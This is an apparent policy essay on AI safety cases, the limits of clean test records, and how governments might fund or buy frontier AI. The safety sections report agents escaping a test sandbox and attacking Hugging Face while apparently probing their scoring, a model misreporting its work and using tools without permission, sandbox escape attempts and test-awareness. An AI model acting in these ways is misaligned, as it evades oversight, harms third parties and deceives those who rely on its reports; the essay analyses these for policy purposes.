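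OpenAI's guidelines call for many sensible kinds of evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions checks of the training data, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and thresholds for blocking a run if a model recognizes that it is being tested. In *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

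The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Zvi calls the list good but doubts that following all of it would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

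The reviewers' employer matters too. Britain introduced compulsory safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and an operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case. At OpenAI, the company's own managers hold the vetoes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage, but the further review it described was by the company's own advisory group and a board committee.

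That autumn, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead the safety case program, and two colleagues, Korbak and Balesni. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three argued that employees need to be free to work closely with independent safety organizations. The letter gives one side of a dispute with a former employer, but its general point doesn't depend on who was right about the dismissals, because reviewers who fear for their jobs are poor judges of their employer's argument.

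### OpenAI as its own judge

Two events in 2026 show how a developer's judgment of its own product can go wrong, and how it can work.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't discover that its agents were probably responsible until July 20.

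*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees told executives months before the attack that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw messages that support their account. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but the exchange shows the weakness of self-regulation, since the people who decided whether the tests were safe enough were also responsible for the release date.

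A regulator that examined models only before release would have acted too late, because the harm came from a test. The FDA's power over trials is a closer comparison, although volunteers in a vaccine trial have agreed to take a risk and Hugging Face had not.

The second event is more favorable to OpenAI. In September it scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests, though no regulator had ordered it to. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

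The decision shows that a company can reject its own product at some cost, but some future decisions will be harder. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to reject it. A referee would matter more for a model that customers loved but that endangered other people. The published reasons also compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor instead of giving a fixed limit, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much deception it would have accepted.

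David Robinson, a safety lead who left OpenAI after overseeing reports for 12 major launches, blames the general approach more than individual decisions. He thinks releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear guarantees periodic failures. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply, although the warnings before the July attack support Robinson's view.

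### What a clean test can rule out

Even a perfectly honest tester can learn only so much from a test with no failures. Suppose each person who receives a vaccine has a probability p of a certain side effect. The chance that nobody in a group of n people has it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of seeing no cases among n people falls to 5% when np is about 3, where p is each person's true risk. So if researchers see no cases, they can be 95% confident that the true risk is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

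The FDA usually wants at least 3,000 people vaccinated in trials. If none of them has a particular side effect, that rules out only risks above about 1 in 1,000. Janssen gave its vaccine to about 22,000 people in its main trial, enough to rule out risks above roughly 1 in 7,000 if none of them had been affected. The vaccine was later linked to blood clots in between three and four people per million doses, so the expected number of cases in the trial was less than 0.1. One volunteer developed such a clot, but researchers couldn't tell from a single case whether the vaccine had caused it. The pattern became clear only after Americans had received almost 7 million doses.

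The same calculation applies to an AI agent. If it completes 10,000 test runs without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, that would mean up to 300 failures a day, or about one every five minutes.

| Test runs with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
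| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate could be far lower. They also assume that the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only half, 10,000 runs with no detected failures would still be consistent with up to about 600 failures a day.

More runs would help, and they are much easier to get than more volunteers. Three million runs at an assumed $1 each would cost $3 million, which a frontier company could easily afford, though long tasks would cost far more. But current models don't always get through testing without failures. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. We can't estimate the rate in ordinary use from that figure without knowing how closely the test resembled ordinary use.

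The rule of three works for a vaccine because the volunteers' bodies respond in much the same way as everyone else's, apart from groups the trial left out. Testing an AI model may resemble its use much less, which is the biggest difficulty with the calculation. Users invent tasks that testers didn't think of, and some deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers connect it to new tools. Unlike a vaccine, the model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere, which is why OpenAI wants to track this during training.

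The runs may not be independent either. All copies of a model share the same flaws, so a tester may learn little more from 10,000 runs on similar tasks than from a few hundred. In the Hugging Face attack the agents also influenced one another, so tests of single agents would have missed anything that happened only when hundreds of them could exchange messages.

### Whether a rough standard would be enough

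One reply is that regulators weren't certain about the vaccines either. The FDA authorized them after only a few months of trials and learned about the Janssen vaccine's clotting risk during the public campaign. The system worked tolerably well because an outside regulator had set a minimum standard, kept monitoring the vaccines and could intervene. On this view, AI can have a regulator before the science of safety is complete. A crude rule applied by an independent regulator could do more good than a sophisticated safety argument that the developer assesses itself.

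For agents with internet access, for example, a regulator could require three million recorded runs, on tasks chosen by outsiders, with no unauthorized entry into anyone else's systems. Independent staff would read a sample of the records, and the company could not release the agent without the regulator's signature. The company could also need permission before running large tests, as drug companies need the FDA's permission before running trials. The number of runs would be somewhat arbitrary, but so was the FDA's 50% threshold. Tests like these might well have caught GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to use outside tools without permission.

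This reply is convincing for failures that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to recover from, but less convincing for rare disasters. A vaccine side effect that strikes one person in a million does its damage gradually, so officials can halt vaccination after the first few cases. A single AI failure could spread to many systems before anyone reacted, and a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. For risks like these, a clean record of three million runs wouldn't be enough to reassure a regulator. The regulator would also need good reasons to think that the worst cases couldn't happen, which a safety case is meant to provide.

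A rough standard would also need to state what the model is for, because the regulator would otherwise have no benefits to weigh against the risks. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and an AI regulator could similarly approve a model for customer service or programming. But a user can switch a general-purpose model from one task to another with one sentence. Doctors can also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they are trained and can lose their licenses.

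These problems would make an AI standard less reliable than the FDA's, but nobody has yet shown that a usable standard can't be written. The problems also don't explain why the United States has none. The language in Executive Order 14409 against stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" suggests a political reason.

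## Ways to contract without a full specification, and who then decides what to build

A government that can't fully describe what it wants can still pay for a prototype, pay for intermediate steps, set a narrower goal, supply inputs or buy a finished product. Each method divides decisions between the company and the state.

| Method | What the government specifies | Who judges completion | What it speeds up | Who chooses the design |
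|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreement | A field of use, then particular tasks | The agency that orders the work | Government use of existing models | The company designs the model, and the agency picks its tasks |
| Milestone payments | A service and the steps toward it | The agency, one step at a time | Development of a product for that service | The company, within the agreed steps |
| Narrow goal | A scored task or a measurable improvement | Contest organizers or the funding agency | AI for one kind of work | The competing teams |
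| Inputs | Who gets the input and on what conditions | Nobody has to judge a product | Whatever companies were already building | The company |
| Purchase of a finished model | Price, security and terms of use | The buyer | Mainly government use | The company, before the sale |

### Prototype agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The work could cover warfighting, intelligence and office systems. The announcement gives no required level of performance for the models.

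Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement, a flexible type of contract that Warp Speed also used. When a contract has a ceiling, the government can spend up to that amount but hasn't promised to. Officials can order a small task, see how it goes and then order another, which suits a buyer still learning what it wants.

Someone must eventually decide whether a prototype worked. Federal law lets an agency follow a successful prototype with a production contract, without a new competition, if companies competed for the original award. But officials can write a separate test for each task, and it is much easier to check whether a tool sorts maintenance records correctly than whether a company has built AGI.

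The awards' stated purpose was to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The companies already had general models and were improving them for other customers, and the announcement included no requirement for a more capable one. The awards are therefore a good precedent for adopting existing models but a poor one for a program to advance the frontier.

### NASA's cargo program

NASA had a much clearer need in 2005. It planned to retire the space shuttle in 2010, and its foreign partners' spacecraft could not carry everything the International Space Station required. GAO's *NASA* (2009) put the shortfall at 40 metric tons of cargo between 2010 and 2015. NASA budgeted $500 million to help companies develop their own cargo vehicles.

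NASA listed the services it wanted, such as delivering cargo inside a pressurized cabin or bringing it back to Earth. Each company proposed a design and a schedule of milestones, which NASA then negotiated. Each milestone had a due date, a fixed payment and success criteria, and NASA paid only after reviewing the evidence. The companies' vehicles still had to meet the space station's technical requirements and pass three rounds of safety review.

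In August 2006 NASA awarded $278 million to SpaceX and $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler missed financial and technical milestones, so NASA ended its agreement in October 2007. By then NASA had paid the company $32.1 million, less than a sixth of its award, for the milestones it had completed. About four months later NASA awarded $170 million of the unspent money to Orbital Sciences. NASA responded to the missed milestones faster than Warp Speed's managers responded to their late candidates.

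Most of the milestones, however, were for preparation, so the payments worked much like push funding in installments. SpaceX received $23.1 million for a project management plan and $10 million for completing a funding round. By June 2009 it had collected $234 million, or 84% of its award, and had flown none of its three demonstration missions.

The companies stood to earn much more from selling flights. In December 2008, before either company had demonstrated its vehicle, NASA ordered 12 missions from SpaceX for about $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for about $1.9 billion. Both companies were delivering cargo by the time NASA published its final report on the development program. The first round of contracts came to 31 missions worth $5.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station*.

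A government could copy this structure for AI, but it would need steps that led toward something it wanted. Suppose a $1 billion agreement paid as follows:

- $200 million for a finished data center
- $300 million for a training run with ten times the computing power of the company's last one
- $300 million for passing an outside safety test
- $200 million for a set score on agreed tasks

Half the money would arrive before anyone had tested the model. The second payment would also reward size even when it added no ability, so a company that learned to get the same ability from a tenth of the computing power would have to run computation it didn't need or renegotiate. The government would have influenced the design without describing the model it wanted. NASA had less of this problem because the companies proposed their own milestones and the final ones were flights.

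### A contest to repair software

In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA asked teams to build systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including some used in health care and other critical services. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that AI models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

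In the final, seven teams each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits, and their systems ran for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring rules.

| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A judgment on whether a reported flaw is real | 0.5 to 1 |
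| A set of linked findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Systems earned full points for immediate submissions and half for those at the last minute. Wrong answers lowered a team's score on the whole challenge. The reduction was negligible if 90% of its submissions were accurate, 6% if half were and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit a simple formula, where r is the share of accurate submissions:

Share of points kept = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

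A team with 10% accuracy would keep only 34% of its points. A few mistakes therefore had little effect on a team's score, but submitting hundreds of guesses was a bad idea.

The organizers gave repairs the most weight because a repair helps software maintainers more than proof of a flaw does. The organizers let the teams choose their methods. Team Atlanta, which won, combined many independent techniques and used eight different repair agents. Trail of Bits, which came second, broke the work into small tasks and gave some of them to mid-priced AI models. Another finalist relied mostly on older testing methods.

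According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found only 37%. We can't credit the contest with the whole improvement, because the general AI models that most teams used were also getting better and the final had different challenges. But the program was cheap, with total prize money that DARPA put at more than $29 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied credits and technical help, but none of them was a finalist, so the contest sped up one use of their models rather than the models' development.

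### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, under the leadership of the Department of Energy. The mission's director, Darío Gil, is quoted in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* as saying that the ultimate goal is to double, within a decade, the "productivity and impact" of the $1 trillion a year that the United States spends on research and development.

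Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, but someone first has to decide what to measure. Counting papers or patents would encourage researchers to produce more of them, whatever their value. It would also be hard to know how much of the improvement in research would have happened anyway. Gil and the heads of two national laboratories declined to define success by any single breakthrough.

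The mission's individual challenges are more specific. The first list, from February 2026, had 26, and FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported 33 by July. Power Magazine mentions targets such as halving the time it takes to deploy nuclear power and cutting operating costs by more than half. The Department of Energy hopes for decisions about the electricity grid "up to 20–100 times faster". A referee could check targets like these if they came with a starting figure and a rule against saving time by skipping safety checks. The words "up to" would also have to be removed from the grid target, because decisions made only twice as fast would satisfy the current wording.

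The mission received more than 5,000 proposals and had started 297 projects by the autumn, so it accepted fewer than 6% of the proposals. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes some of the larger projects. One team plans to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and another wants to cut some chip-design work from months to minutes. After a year, officials mostly cite numbers of proposals, partners and dollars as signs of progress. It would be unfair to expect major discoveries yet from projects selected in July or later.

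With so many projects, the mission could test its methods. Officials could take a few hundred proposals of similar quality, fund half of them by lottery and compare the two groups' results several years later. That would show whether the program helped those teams, though it wouldn't measure the productivity of American science as a whole.

Officials choose the challenges and the winning proposals, while the teams choose their methods and usually own what they invent. The government therefore chooses scientific problems, many of them in energy and national security, and leaves the design of general AI models to the companies that already build them.

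### Pointing frontier AI at cancer

In his Townhall column, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, proposes aiming the Genesis Mission at curing cancer before the President's term ends in January 2029. He acknowledges that President Nixon's war on cancer and President Biden's Cancer Moonshot both failed to deliver a cure. He argues that the situation is different now because computing power may be what limits biomedical discovery, and American companies have the most of it.

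More computing power doesn't answer the objection from Robertson and Wu that cancer is too many diseases to be a single goal. It also can't shorten the wait for patients' outcomes. Doctors often use five years of survival as a benchmark for successful treatment, but a drug that entered human trials in December 2026 would have about two years of results by the deadline. If finding a drug took three years of a ten-year process and AI eliminated that step, the process would still take seven years.

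A narrower goal would avoid the first problem. The government could name one type of leukemia with a five-year survival rate of 50% and promise to pay for a treatment that raised that rate to 70%. A trial with about 90 patients in each group would have a roughly 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and the FDA could judge the result. Genesis already includes work on childhood cancer, which could supply a suitable target.

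However, this would be a program to treat leukemia, and it might not speed up frontier AI at all, because a company that found the drug through ordinary chemistry would earn the same payment. Paying for the drug regardless of how it was found is an advantage for someone who mainly wants the cure.

Thayer also wants each frontier developer to spend at least 75% of its computing power on serving businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate that developers now spend less than 40% on running their existing systems. If the figure were exactly 40%, the share left for development would fall from 60% to 25%, and a company would need 2.4 times as much computing power in total to develop new models at its old pace. Thayer accepts this because he wants companies to stop racing toward AI that improves itself, but it makes his plan more a limit on frontier development than a way to speed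 it up.

He expects the outside evaluators from the White House accord to check compliance. They would need a rule for telling the two kinds of work apart, because an AI agent writing code for a bank uses a data center in much the same way as one writing code for its own successor.

### Computing power, electricity and permits

A government can also help companies get what they need to build AI, without defining success. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Officials could approve power lines sooner or guarantee loans for data centers. They would only need to check that the company had built the data center, and the company would decide what to train there.

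The time saved depends on where the delays are. Suppose a data center takes 36 months to finish, with 30 months for construction and equipment and six spent waiting for a decision on its grid connection. Making that decision 20 times faster would save 5.7 months, but making it 100 times faster would save only about a week more, and construction and equipment would still take 30 months.

Priority orders can shorten the wait for equipment, but they don't increase supply. Robertson and Wu report that the Defense Department put priority ratings on 18 contracts during Warp Speed, and they advise using this power sparingly. If a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 150, giving an AI company all 40 it wants leaves 60 for customers who ordered 110. Few people objected when vaccines came first. Giving data centers priority would be more controversial, because the customers who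 have to wait might include hospitals, electricity companies or rival AI developers.

When chips are scarce, officials have to choose among companies even if they never evaluate an AI model. Sebastien Laye's plan in the Washington Examiner would have the government coordinate computing power and fund ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups, so someone would have to decide which projects got the chips.

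Belfield would allow only developers that accepted oversight to acquire enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. They would tell the government before starting a run and, as the risks grew, submit an assessment of its dangers. Later, they might need regulators' approval for the largest runs and for releasing the resulting models. These rules wouldn't specify a product, but officials who could refuse a training run would strongly influence what companies build.

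The approach assumes that progress will keep depending heavily on computing power. Belfield recognizes that better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken the case for the approach.

### Would public money add speed?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. At that rate, about $2 billion a day, they would spend the $800 million combined ceiling of the Pentagon's four awards in less than ten hours and the $12.8 billion of Warp Speed's initial vaccine awards in six and a half days.

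The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the same data centers also serve ordinary cloud customers. But even if only a fifth of the spending were for frontier AI, the vaccine awards would equal only about a month of that fifth.

A government should also consider what the companies would have done without its help. Let q be the chance that a company would have produced the same result just as soon without payment. Then:

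Cost per extra result = payment ÷ (1 − q)

If the government pays $1 billion for a result and q is 20%, each result it caused costs $1.25 billion. If q is 90%, the cost is $10 billion. For general frontier models, q is probably high, since several companies are already competing to build them and expect to profit. It was much lower for large-scale vaccine manufacturing before the trials had finished, when most companies would not have taken the whole risk themselves.

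Public money is more likely to speed up work that companies neglect. Few companies want to pay for data that their competitors can use, or to repair software that everyone uses for free. As part of the Genesis Mission, the National Science Foundation plans to spend $100 million on preparing scientific data for AI and more than $400 million on 20 sites for experiments. This spending would contribute less if the money came out of other research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Gil disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

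Genesis is short of money for its ambitions. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* put federal commitments at more than $5 billion and industry's contributions, mostly in kind, at $2.5 billion. Both houses of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft recommended about $468 million for work related to Genesis.

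The government's legal powers may matter more than its budget. A company with plenty of money still needs government approval for a power line, so faster permits could get a data center built sooner when extra money would not. The case for spending would be stronger if investors lost confidence in AI, because guaranteed government orders could then keep development going.

### Buying a finished model

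The simplest method is to buy access to a model a company has already built. Alongside its 2025 awards, the Pentagon was giving staff across its commands general-purpose access to several AI models. The buyer can try the product first and cancel if it's unsatisfied, so it doesn't need a success criterion for development. The contract still has to specify what the buyer may do with the model.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over this in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither changed its position. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court.

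Both sides had serious arguments. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier, should determine how the military uses its tools. A company that can forbid some uses might do so during a crisis. Anthropic argued that its models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI made possible. A company is also normally free to decline a sale.

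The dispute was about what Hart and colleagues call residual control, the power to decide what a contract leaves open. This power is unusually valuable for a general-purpose model because nobody can list all the model's uses in advance. A contract that permits any lawful use gives this power to the buyer. Exceptions leave some of it with the seller, who may also have to interpret them when it is unclear whether they cover a new use.

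Terms of use can also affect design. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a military customer might need a model with different training. Anthropic already offered the government separate versions called Claude Gov. If a large customer agreed to buy a model only if the developer removed a refusal, the customer would be deciding part of the product's design.

Competition limits the power of both sides. The Pentagon had three other companies with similar awards, and Anthropic had many other customers. If the government had only one supplier, or the supplier depended on one government contract, the outcome would reflect bargaining power more than which terms were wiser.

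### Accelerating without choosing

The most convincing plan for a neutral state would combine help open to everyone with separate safety laws. Congress could speed up permits for any data center that met fixed standards for electricity, water and construction, whoever owned it. Officials would not compare companies or judge their models. A regulator would set safety limits for all developers, including those that had received no help.

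This arrangement has precedents. A government that builds roads speeds up trade without deciding what the trucks carry, and it regulates dangerous cargo under separate laws. With vaccines, too, one group of officials paid the companies and another approved the product.

However, the state would give up its say over which benefits AI produced. A government that sped up AI because it wanted new medicines might get better advertising instead. Officials could accept that risk if they believed that companies would mostly build what the public valued. They would also need a safety law that let regulators refuse approval, which the United States does not have for frontier AI.

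### Where the choices go

A skeptic would reply that help on equal terms rarely stays equal. Once electricity or chips run short, someone has to decide who gets them first. Congress might then ask for something in return, such as a tenth of each data center's computing power for public research. Each condition could be reasonable, but together they would amount to a policy on what AI is for, possibly without Congress ever having debated that policy as a whole.

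Technical rules can hide important choices. In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, a team could submit a repair only for a flaw that its own system had found. Zhang and colleagues explain that this disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them. For the final, the organizers tested each repair against the flaws that all the teams had found. The change was sensible, but it altered which kind of AI was likely to win, and contest staff made that decision rather than elected officials.

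These choices still differ greatly in size. NASA's decision that it wanted cargo delivered to a space station was much smaller than deciding how to design a rocket. If every such decision counted as "deciding what to build", every public purchase would involve it, and the argument about frontier AI would be true but trivial. The objection is stronger when a few officials control something every developer needs, such as permission for large training runs.

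The methods also differ in what they can accelerate. Prototypes, contests and scientific challenges gave officials a say over particular uses of AI but did little to advance the general models on which those uses depend. Faster permits and more electricity could advance those models, but they give officials hardly any influence over the result unless officials attach conditions. NASA was able to both speed up a new product and control its purpose because a cargo spacecraft has one main use.
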